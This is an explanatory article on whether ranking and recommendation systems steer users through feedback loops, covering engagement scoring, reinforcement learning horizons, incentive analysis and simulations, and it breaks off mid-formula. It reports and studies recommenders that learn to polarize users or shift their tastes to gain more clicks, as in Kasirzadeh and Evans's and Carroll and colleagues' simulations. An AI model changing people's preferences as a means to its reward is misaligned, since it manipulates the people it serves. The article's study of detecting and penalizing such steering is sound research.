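# Can deployed ranking and recommendation systems drift into goal-directed behavior through feedback?

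## How recommenders learn from the people they serve

A recommender is a system that chooses or orders the items a person sees, such as the posts in a news feed, the next clip in a video queue or the results of a search. Large websites depend on recommenders because their catalogues are too big for anyone to browse. Instagram's discovery page, Explore, draws on billions of posts and serves hundreds of millions of people a day, according to an engineering post by Instagram's owner, Meta (2023). Recommenders choose items using statistical models that predict how a given person will respond to a given item. Engineers train these models on records of what people clicked, watched, liked and skipped. These recorded responses are usually called engagement.

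The records depend on the recommender, because people can click only on what it shows them, and what they see may change what they like or whether they come back. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which users' choices supply the training data and the trained model influences their next choices. Researchers disagree about the effects of this loop, and in particular about whether the recommender can come to push users in whatever direction raises its score.

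### One pass through a video feed

Facebook Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, is a convenient example because Meta publishes an outline of how it works. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system first collects videos that might interest the person: videos from accounts they follow, videos like those they recently watched, and videos from similar accounts. A small, fast model cuts this pool to between 10 and 100 videos. Further models then predict how the person will respond to each remaining video, including how long they will watch, whether they will finish, and whether they will like it, skip it, hide it or ask for less of the same. The inputs are mostly past behaviour, both the person's own (recent likes, watches, shares and comments) and other people's (how often viewers watched the video to the end).

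To rank items, the system has to combine its predictions about each one into a single number. Meta's engineers have explained that Explore multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for unwelcome responses. Suppose, with invented weights, that a click counts 1, a like counts 5 and a request to see less counts −20. A video with a 30 percent chance of a click, a 4 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a "see less" scores 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.30. Another video, with chances of 20, 6 and 0.2 percent, scores 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.46 and ranks higher, although a click is less likely. If likes counted only 1 and "see less" counted 0, the first video would win, 0.34 to 0.26, with the same predictions. People at the company set the weights, or set the target that an automatic tuning procedure works towards.

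The engagement formula that Twitter released also multiplied predicted probabilities by weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains. After scoring posts, Meta's Explore also applies some hand-written rules that, for example, remove or demote potentially harmful posts or stop one author from filling several places in a row.

The person finishes the first video, swipes past the second after a moment and likes the third. The system logs each response with the information it had when it made its prediction, and these pairs become training data. Engineers then fit the model again on the enlarged record, which is called retraining, and the new version ranks videos for the next visit.

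Retraining is frequent. Explore's models retrain every hour. The ranking model for the Disney+ homepage retrains several times a week on hundreds of millions of samples from the past several months, according to *DRanker* (2026). ByteDance, which created TikTok, trains its models continuously on incoming responses. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than a tenth of the stored parameters describing users and items in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes, and that accuracy fell quickly when updates stopped. They also cite industry findings that an update delay of more than five minutes measurably reduces engagement. These findings show that the feedback loop is short, but not that people's tastes change by the minute, since new videos and new events would also make an old model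 stale.

Recommenders learn from behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to what people want. Someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that watch time alone cannot reliably separate these reasons. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3 percent of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules of thumb. A small model that predicts the survey answers raised this to 63.2 percent, and the Reels score now includes its output.

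### What each kind of learner optimizes

The models in this pipeline mostly learn by supervised prediction. The training program gives the model a logged case (a person, a video and a time of day), compares the model's prediction with what the person did, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The objective is only accuracy, so correctly predicting that someone will skip a video counts as much as correctly predicting that they will finish it. Some responses count more than others only later, when the system sorts the videos by their weighted score.

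A bandit algorithm optimizes users' responses directly. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the algorithm is in the position of a gambler who has to find out which of several machines pays best while playing them. *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce* (Liu and Li, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends one new film to each customer and receives a reward of 1 if the customer watches it and 0 if not. The service never learns what the customer would have done with the other films. The algorithm therefore has to use some recommendations to test films and the rest to recommend the film with the best record so far.

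In the standard version of bandit methods, as Murphy (2024) defines it in *Reinforcement Learning*, an action affects the reward but not the situation the algorithm faces next. This strong simplification treats each customer as unaffected by the system's earlier actions, which may well be false. Under this assumption, planning beyond the current recommendation can't increase the algorithm's total reward, except through what it learns by experimenting.

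In practice, prediction and bandit methods differ little. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the common solution to a bandit problem as estimating each option's reward and picking the option with the highest estimate. It adds that most people who build such systems do not call them bandits. The video feed described above works much like this.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner's action can change the next situation, and the learner optimizes the total of present and later rewards. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the usual setup for a recommender: the state is the user's history, the action is the item shown, the reward is the user's feedback, and each action changes the history on which the next choice is based. Liu and Li point out that on a shopping site, what a customer sees on the search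 page affects what they do on the product page, and the sale comes only at the end.

The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written as γ (gamma), determines how much later rewards count. The learner counts the immediate reward in full, multiplies the next by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. For example, a recommender planning for two visits might have a choice of two videos for the first. A sensational clip holds the viewer for 10 minutes today but leaves them tired of the app, so they stay for only 2 minutes tomorrow. The first episode of a series holds them for 7 minutes today and brings them back for 8 tomorrow. With minutes watched as the reward, the clip is worth 10 + 2γ and the episode is worth 7 + 8γ.

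| Discount factor | Sensational clip | First episode | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | clip |
| 0.5 | 11 | 11 | tie |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | 14.2 | episode |

When γ is 0, the learner is short-sighted, or "myopic", and tomorrow's minutes don't affect today's choice. When γ is 0.9, it has a long horizon and picks the episode because of its effect on the viewer. That looks like an improvement in this example, but the arithmetic would be the same if the 8 minutes came from a habit the viewer regretted, because the reward counts minutes regardless of why the viewer stayed.

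The length of the horizon also depends on what counts as a step. Murphy gives a rule of thumb that a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead. That is a few minutes of scrolling if each step is one video, or nearly three weeks if each step is a day. Even without a discount factor, a supervised model can look slightly beyond the current item if engineers train it to predict what happens next. For Reels, for example, one of the responses Meta predicts is whether a person will keep watching reels after opening this one.

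### How companies choose between versions

A second, slower selection process runs on top of training. When engineers have a new model, or new weights for the score, they usually try it on live users in an A/B test. A program randomly assigns each user to the old version or the new one, and after some days the engineers compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a difference in results to the change. Technology companies run hundreds or thousands of these tests at once, each with millions of users (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022, *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*).

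Meta tested its survey-based model in this way on more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Many gains are far smaller. *MPFormer* (2025) reports that a new method of gathering candidate videos raised total watch time by 0.426 percent in a seven-day test on a tenth of the traffic of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025) reports that changing how Kuaishou's system combines its predictions into one ranking increased time in the app by 1.39 percent.

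These tests matter for the feedback question because they select models by their results. A company may deploy a model trained only to predict the next click because people who used it for a week spent longer in the app. The company's choice can therefore reward effects that the model's training ignored. How much it does so depends on what the test measures and for how long, since a seven-day test will miss a change in users that takes a year.

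Both versions in an A/B test usually learn from the same pool of data. In an example from *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), the new version shows more recent posts, and the clicks on those posts also train the old version. Brennan, Lin and Peng call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and they found it in a large test on a global recommender. An ordinary A/B test therefore cannot show how users and the model would have developed with either version alone.

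### Two ways to predict clicks better

Suppose a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that this accuracy can rise either because the system gets better at predicting its users or because its users become easier to predict.

If a viewer picks cooking videos half the time and football the other half, a model that uses only this fact will guess right half the time. If the model also learns that she mostly watches cooking on weekday evenings and football at weekends, it may reach 90 percent without any change in her habits. But if a winter of being shown mostly cooking videos has led her to choose cooking nine times out of ten, a model that always guesses "cooking" also reaches 90 percent, even though it has learned nothing more about her. Krueger and colleagues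 call this kind of change in her choices auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. They do not regard it as bad in itself. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to change its own input data by making drivers brake.

Users as a group can become more predictable without any individual changing. If a system predicts 50 users with 90 percent accuracy and another 50 with 60 percent, its average accuracy is 75 percent. If 40 of the less predictable users then leave, the average rises to 85 percent, though nobody's tastes have changed and the model has not improved. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender that separates changes in users' tastes from changes in who uses the service. Each type of user has interests (what they click on) and loyalty (how often they turn up). Showing an article on a topic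 always increases interest in that topic, while loyalty rises or falls with how much the user liked the top article. Because the researchers wrote both effects into the simulation, it can show how different learners respond to them, but not how strong they are among real people.

It is easy to miss in data whether individual users have changed or the mix of users has. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of voice assistants that work less well for non-native speakers. Some of those speakers stop using the product, so the company collects training data mainly from native speakers, and the next model may be even worse for non-native speakers. The company may not notice, because people who leave stop producing data. Similarly, average behaviour on a news app could become more partisan because the app has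 changed its readers' opinions or because moderate readers have left.

A recommender's logs can change even when the user's interests don't. Pagan and colleagues note that the time someone spends on a topic depends partly on how often the system offers it. If the system offers more cooking videos, a viewer may watch more of them without becoming more interested in cooking. Retraining on those logs can then make the system recommend cooking even more often. To find out whether a person's interests have changed, a researcher needs some measure other than clicks on items the system selected.

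These changes in users, or in who uses the system, count as drift if the system causes them, whether or not they help its score. Steering is drift that happens because it raises the score. The question is whether the feedback loop leads deployed recommenders to steer, in a way that deserves to be called goal-directed, or only to drift.

Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that recommenders learn to change their users because the changed users click more. Others argue that repeated retraining shifts users and model together without anything aiming at the result. A third view is that people set the direction of these changes, since users seek out what they already want and companies decide what to measure and reward.

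## What would count as a goal in a ranking system

Suppose a newspaper's app puts one item at the top of the screen on each visit, either a news story or a match report. In spring its readers mostly choose news. A year later they mostly choose sport. Someone looking back over that year could make any of four claims about the feed, each stronger than the one before:

1. The feed influenced its readers: without its recommendations they would have moved towards sport more slowly, or not at all.
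2. The influence fed back into training: the readers' new clicks went into the logs, and retraining fitted the model to them.
3. The changed readers raised the feed's score: they click on sport more often than they used to click on news.
4. The change happened because it raised the score: the feed recommended sport on account of the extra clicks it would later get from readers whose tastes had changed.

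Only the fourth claim describes steering. If the first three are true and the fourth is false, the feed has caused drift that happens to improve its results. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but that isn't why it is that size.

The difference matters in practice. If the editors limit match reports to one a day, a drifting feed will probably just influence its readers less, while a steering feed may find another way to make them click more.

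A ranking system does not need a mind to have a goal in this sense. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use the word "intent" for behaviour that results from reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that the word implies nothing about an AI system's mental life or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. It is difficult to tell from outside whether a system is reasoning or planning in this way, and researchers have proposed several formal tests.

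### Influence and incentives

Even the claim that a feed influenced its readers needs a comparison. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare how a person's preferences, beliefs and moods develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. The system influences the person if the two differ. For a newspaper feed, "doing nothing" could mean showing an empty screen or listing articles by date, and in a World Cup year readers' interests would shift towards sport under either.

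Under the same paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that maximizes it influences them. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.) The influence can be a side effect or a means to the objective. In the paper's clickbait example, a learner that counts only the present click always chooses clickbait, which leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Every best policy for this learner changes the user, so the incentive exists. But the disillusionment doesn't help the learner and reduces its later clicks. A system can therefore have an incentive to influence people, in this sense, without steering them.

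Krueger and colleagues make finer distinctions. An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. For example, any model would do better on a test if it memorized the answers, so that incentive is always present, but engineers hide it by keeping the answers out of the training data. Similarly, the incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict is hidden from a short-sighted learner, which doesn't account for how its recommendations affect who comes back.

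Observing a recommender's behaviour reveals little about whether an incentive is hidden from it. It may fail to pursue an incentive because the incentive is hidden, because it has too little data, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues note that the behaviour may also occur incidentally when the incentive is hidden. The newspaper feed might turn its readers into sports fans, and benefit from it, even though the incentive to do so stayed hidden.

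### The path through the reader's tastes

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to look for incentives before anyone trains the system. The method uses a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the system's decision, one or more for its score, and others for relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. In the newspaper's diagram, one arrow runs from today's recommendation to today's clicks, which count towards the score. Another runs from today's recommendation to the reader's tastes tomorrow, and a third runs from those tastes to tomorrow's clicks, which may also count.

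A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its score through that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the score. A reader's tastes after a recommendation meet this condition because the recommendation can change them and they affect later clicks, whereas no recommendation can alter the tastes the reader had beforehand.

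In the formal definition, U is the total score and X is the variable in question. U(X_d) is the score when everything stays as it was except that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. An incentive on X exists if, for every best policy, the expected values of U(X_d) and U differ.

In an invented example, a feed gets 100 visits a month, which bring 30 clicks if it shows news and 20 if it shows match reports. Showing match reports for a month permanently raises their monthly clicks from 20 to 35. A year of news brings 12 × 30 = 360 clicks. A year of match reports brings 20 in the first month and 35 in each of the other eleven, 405 in all, so it is the best plan for a feed that maximizes clicks over the whole year. If readers instead had the tastes they would have had after a year of news, the same year of match reports would bring only 12 × 20 = 240 clicks. Because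 this total differs from 405, the feed has an instrumental control incentive on its readers' tastes.

If the score counts only the click on the current item, changing people's tastes doesn't affect the score, so the incentive to change them disappears, even though match reports still do change people. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects, which makes their definition narrower than the one based on doing nothing, and closer to steering.

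A diagram still only establishes a possibility. It doesn't show how strong an incentive is, whether any particular learner will act on it, or whether the arrows are correct.

### Has the recommender acted on it?

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions or tastes as a means to later engagement, and they distinguish the possibility of tampering from the act. They first argue that a diagram of the system needs a node for the user's tastes as well as one for the click record. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the pictures. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.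 Designers want the recommender to improve the click record by making good recommendations, and the worry is that it could do so by changing the user's tastes instead.

They call tampering "learnable" if the recommender can affect users' preferences and would increase its expected reward by doing so. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for tampering to occur. A recommender "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

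This comparison is attractive because it lets researchers test a causal claim, at least in a simulation. But it can lead them to mistake drift for goal-directed behavior.

Suppose the newspaper's feed counts only the current click. A football tournament begins, clicks on match reports rise from 20 to 40 per 100 visits, and after retraining the feed puts match reports on top. By the time the tournament ends, a month of match reports has given readers a lasting taste for sport, and they now click on it 35 times per 100 visits. News gets only 30, so the feed keeps sport on top. In the comparison world, match reports don't change readers' tastes. When the tournament ends, clicks on sport fall back to 20, and the retrained feed puts news back on top.

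Now a reader returns from a long holiday with no recent clicks on record. In the first world the feed offers her a match report, and in the second a news story. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, the feed exploits user tampering. Yet a recommendation never got credit for later clicks. The model always chose the item more likely to be clicked at that moment, and readers changed as a side effect.

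The test goes wrong because readers whose tastes have changed affect a recommender in two ways. Their clicks enter the training data, so the model learns what they like now. In a long-horizon learner, their clicks also count as reward for the earlier recommendations that changed their tastes. The comparison world removes both effects at once, so a difference between the worlds could come from either, but steering requires the reward effect.

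One repair would be to require that tampering be learnable as well as exploited. That would exclude the short-sighted feed, because changing users' tastes can't raise a score that counts only the current click. It would still include a long-horizon learner that has too little data to discover the strategy and drifts through the tournament as the feed does. The objection mostly doesn't apply to Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, because their learner gives up early clicks to gain more later, which drift alone would be unlikely to produce.

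### Systems that would act differently

Kenton and colleagues address the more general question of how to recognize an agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximizing firm, for example, would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

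The proposal elaborates an older idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The stance works well for a thermostat, since someone who supposes that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees will correctly predict when the heating comes on. But the stance can't settle whether the newspaper feed is steering or drifting, because describing the feed as "wanting" readers who like sport could predict its recommendations equally well in both cases.

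Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies the thermostat differently. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same holds for most models trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is fixed and won't respond if its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

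Between two rounds of retraining, a recommender is like the thermostat. If match reports suddenly began to put readers off sport, the model would keep recommending them until engineers retrained it. A test for goals should therefore cover the whole cycle of deployment and retraining. But adaptation over that cycle is not enough to distinguish steering from drift. Even a short-sighted feed would adapt to its effects on people, showing fewer match reports after retraining because its data had changed. This would happen even if training never rewarded a recommendation for changing anyone.

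As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes, so that the recommender would gain nothing by changing the user. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks, so its predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy, depend on how people react to recommendations. They interpret this dependence as goal-directed influence. That interpretation fits if the model gives an early post credit for the later clicks it produced by changing the reader's mind, but not if the model has merely learned what changed readers like. Everitt and colleagues had already warned that the predictions must leave out the effect of earlier posts.

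The formal version of *Discovering Agents* gives a more precise test, using the example of a mouse on ice that tries to reach some cheese and sometimes slips the wrong way. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides in the opposite direction, it learns to set off the other way. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. A researcher can likewise ask whether readers' tastes shape a feed's recommendations as a means to later clicks.

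### Cutting off the later gains

To answer that, the researcher should change only how training assigns credit, so that a recommendation gets none for later clicks it caused by changing the reader's tastes. Readers still change, and their new clicks still enter the training data. If the recommendations stay the same, those later clicks did not cause them and the feed was drifting. If the recommendations change, the later clicks were part of the cause.

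Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) show how to construct such a reward in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call the user's preferences "delicate", meaning it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. Their method scores each action as if those preferences had developed the way they would have under some default, such as random recommendations.

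In a small demonstration, a learner earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point for going the long way, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. A learner with the modified reward goes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this learner takes the short path, so it responds to the change without having any incentive to cause it.

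The method distinguishes the newspaper's two feeds. The long-horizon feed chose a year of match reports because they brought 405 clicks, compared with 360 for news. Once the gains from changed tastes are removed, a first month of match reports still brings 20 clicks, but the other eleven months bring at most 30 each, from news. The total is 350, less than 360, so the feed switches back to news, which shows that it was steering readers' tastes. The short-sighted feed's choice after the tournament doesn't change, because its reward never included later clicks. It keeps recommending sport to readers who now like sport.

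Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. With the modified reward, users' tastes drifted more slowly, and accuracy stayed about the same. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. The reduction suggests that part of the original drift was steering, while the rest would have happened without any incentive to steer. It is not possible to tell from the simulation how large each part is on a real platform.

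The table applies all these tests to the two feeds and the thermostat. For the thermostat, the room takes the place of the reader, and the score is how close the temperature is to 20 degrees.

| Test | Short-sighted feed | Long-horizon feed | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influences readers (or the room) | yes | yes | yes |
| Incentive present, revealed, pursued | present but hidden | all three | present, but the device does not learn |
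| Instrumental control incentive | no | yes, on tastes | yes, on temperature |
| Tampering learnable | no | yes | not by the device |
| Tampering exploited | yes | yes | only counting its designers |
| Would adapt to different effects | after retraining | after retraining | only counting its designers |
| Intentional stance predicts it | yes | yes | yes |
| Changes when later gains are cut off | no | yes | only counting its designers |

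A positive result in the last row does not prove harm. A long-horizon learner may avoid clickbait because disillusioned readers click less. If the later consequences were cut off, it would return to clickbait, so by this test it was guiding readers' attitudes towards a goal, in a way that many of them might welcome.

The test is also hard to carry out. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone cannot measure the required effects over more than one step, so researchers also need a simulation or further assumptions. A cruder substitute is to retrain the same recommender with a discount factor of 0 and compare the two sets of recommendations. But the zero discount factor also removes later gains unrelated to changed tastes, such as those from a reader who returns to finish a series.

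Finally, the result depends on what one counts as part of the system. Even if every model is short-sighted, the newspaper may keep whichever version gets the most clicks in a three-month A/B test, and those clicks include ones from readers whom the model has changed. To test this larger system, a researcher would need to remove those clicks from the newspaper's comparison too and see whether the newspaper chose a different version. If so, the steering would belong to the models and the selection process together, just as the thermostat has a goal only together with its designers.

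## The view that recommenders learn to change their users

The best-known argument that recommenders steer people comes from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that a social media algorithm built to get as many clicks as possible will not only find items people already like but also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm will push users towards extremes. In the book, he blames this process for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. He repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures, where, according to Computing's *Social media*, he said the algorithm learns to modify "the state of its environment — in this case, the user's mind" to increase its reward.

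### The steps of the argument

Russell starts from the premise that companies typically design recommendation algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a person clicks on what they see. This is a simplification, since the ranking score of a feed such as Facebook Reels combines many kinds of response. But the argument would work equally well with watch time or return visits in place of clicks. It does require a learning algorithm that is rewarded for how people respond after it has changed them.

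He then claims that predictable users bring more clicks, which is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose one reader clicks on 30 percent of political articles whatever their slant, while another clicks on 50 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones. If a feed shows equal numbers of both, each reader clicks on 30 percent of the articles. If the feed learns to show the second reader only left-wing articles, she will click on 50 percent, but no mix of left and right will raise the first reader's rate above 30 percent. Turning the first reader into someone like the second would bring 20 more clicks per 100 articles.

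However, predictability raises click-through only if the person reliably clicks on some kind of content and the platform has enough of it. A model can predict perfectly that someone who has lost all interest will never click, but this doesn't bring the feed any more clicks.

It is plausible that people with extreme political views are more predictable, because a committed partisan may click almost entirely on one side's articles, but this is an empirical question. A devoted cook may be just as predictable. Even if the premise is true, radicalizing people is only one of many ways to make their clicks easier to predict, and the argument includes no reason to think it is the easiest way.

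The argument also assumes that recommendations can change what people want by enough to matter. This is its most important empirical premise, and later clicks alone aren't enough to confirm it. A viewer who keeps clicking on a newly discovered channel may have wanted such videos all along.

The last step is that the algorithm learns to exploit all this. To do so, it has to detect a recommendation's effect on clicks days or weeks later among everything else that influences a person, and sceptics doubt that it could. A feed full of extreme posts also has a simpler explanation, because such posts get clicks today. An algorithm that considers only immediate clicks would show them too, and any radicalization would be a side effect. Whether an algorithm would discover the longer-term strategy is again an empirical question, and researchers have studied it in simulations, where they can build in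 the other premises.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one after another. Each post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The population consists of five types of user, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
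| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender's input doesn't include these probabilities, only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked on. Its reward is 1 point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click at the end of the session counts almost as much as one at the beginning.

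The researchers also wrote a rule for how users change. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the rule multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The same happens to right-wing users who see left-wing posts, while centrists do not change. The rule deliberately simplifies work by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

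The recommender learns by tabular Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry, Q(s, a), for every situation s and every possible recommendation a. Each entry estimates the total reward from that point on if the recommender shows a and makes the best choices afterwards. After each recommendation, the program corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

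Here r is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, γ is the discount factor, and α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best recommendation in the next situation, s′. This term passes the value of later clicks back, one step at a time, to the earlier recommendations that made them more likely.

Large-scale research systems usually replace the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans kept the table because tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might have settled on a good policy that did not polarize users even if a polarizing one was better. Their result therefore tests whether polarizing users increases reward in the simulation more than it tests whether an industrial system would learn to do it.

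With left-wing users, the trained recommender went through three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. With right-wing users it followed the same pattern with left and right reversed. It showed centrists posts that matched their preferences, which it could not change.

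The same phases appeared with user types absent from the training population, such as one with a 50 percent chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 5 percent chance of clicking on other posts. Repeated training runs also produced much the same policy.

Whether polarizing users brings more clicks depends on the strength of the polarization rule, which is set before any learning begins. The strong-left user is expected to click on 12 of 30 left-wing posts (30 × 0.40). Suppose, using an invented factor, that each right-wing post multiplies her interest in left-wing posts by 1.1. Showing her six right-wing posts first brings only 0.6 expected clicks but raises her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to 0.71. The other 24 posts, all left-wing, then bring 17 clicks, for a total of 17.6. If the factor is only 1.02, the probability rises to just 0.45 and the total is 11.4, less than the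 12 from showing her only left-wing posts. The simulation shows that a learner can find the polarizing strategy when it brings more clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their recommender with a crude baseline that shows random posts for the first third of the session and then always recommends the source with the best record so far. The baseline earned a similar total reward. They think this adds to the concern, because training kept leading to a polarizing policy even though other policies did about as well. One could also conclude that a company would lose little by ruling out the polarizing policy.

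However, this comparison does not isolate the gain from polarization. On average, about three of the baseline's ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the baseline also unintentionally polarizes partisan users. A recommender that never shows partisans posts from the other side would be a better comparison.

### Users who become easier to please

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarized users are valuable because they click more on one source. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues modelled predictability more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

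Their simulation represents a user's tastes as a direction on a circle, like a compass bearing, and does the same for each kind of item. The engagement value of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 if the item matches the user's tastes perfectly, 0 if it lies at right angles to them and −1 if it lies in the opposite direction. At each step the recommender shows a mixture of items, and the user picks one with a probability proportional to

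(the item's share of the mixture) × e^(β × match).

The number β (beta) determines how reliably the user picks what suits them. For example, if half the items match perfectly and half have a match of 0, a user with a β of 1 picks a matching item 73 percent of the time, and a user with a β of 4 does so 98 percent of the time. The researchers made β depend on the user's tastes, with a small peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a larger peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users with tastes near 270 degrees therefore choose much less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

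All the simulated users start with tastes around 130 degrees. Their tastes then change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users expect future feeds to resemble the present one and lean towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. A feed dominated by one kind of item therefore tends to shift users' tastes towards that kind of item.

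Carroll and colleagues used the same algorithm to train a short-sighted recommender, with a discount factor of 0, and a long-horizon one, with a discount factor of 0.99. The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. Its total engagement was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original tastes, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Items picked at random would average 0 on this measure, so the long-horizon recommender's choices suited users' original tastes no better than random ones.

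In this simulation, the short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less strongly, even though it had no incentive to change them. Only the additional shift under long-horizon training could therefore be steering.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to change users, and that not all real settings are like this. By including a region of taste in which people choose far more predictably than elsewhere, they in effect assumed Russell's premise about extreme users.

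### Penalizing the shift

As a remedy, the same paper proposes that before deploying a recommender, a company estimate how it will change users' tastes, compare those changes with ones the company considers safe, and penalize the recommender for departing from the safe ones.

One possible standard is the user's initial tastes. But people change for many reasons, and a recommender that tried to prevent all change would be a poor one, so the authors add a second standard, which they call the natural preference shift. Ideally, this would be how a person's tastes would develop if they had access to all content and could take it all in. Nobody can observe that, so the authors use how tastes develop when recommendations are random. In their simulation, most users drift towards about 80 degrees under random recommendations, while the long-horizon recommender draws them towards 270.

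Random recommendations are a debatable standard for what is "natural", because a random feed also influences people and few people would choose what to read that way. Their advantage is that the shift they cause does not depend on what raises a company's score.

To calculate the penalty, let r(u) be how well the items a user picks suit some set of tastes u. The user's current tastes are u_now, and the tastes under the safe standard are u_safe. The distance between them is the sum, over all steps, of

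r(u_now) − r(u_safe).

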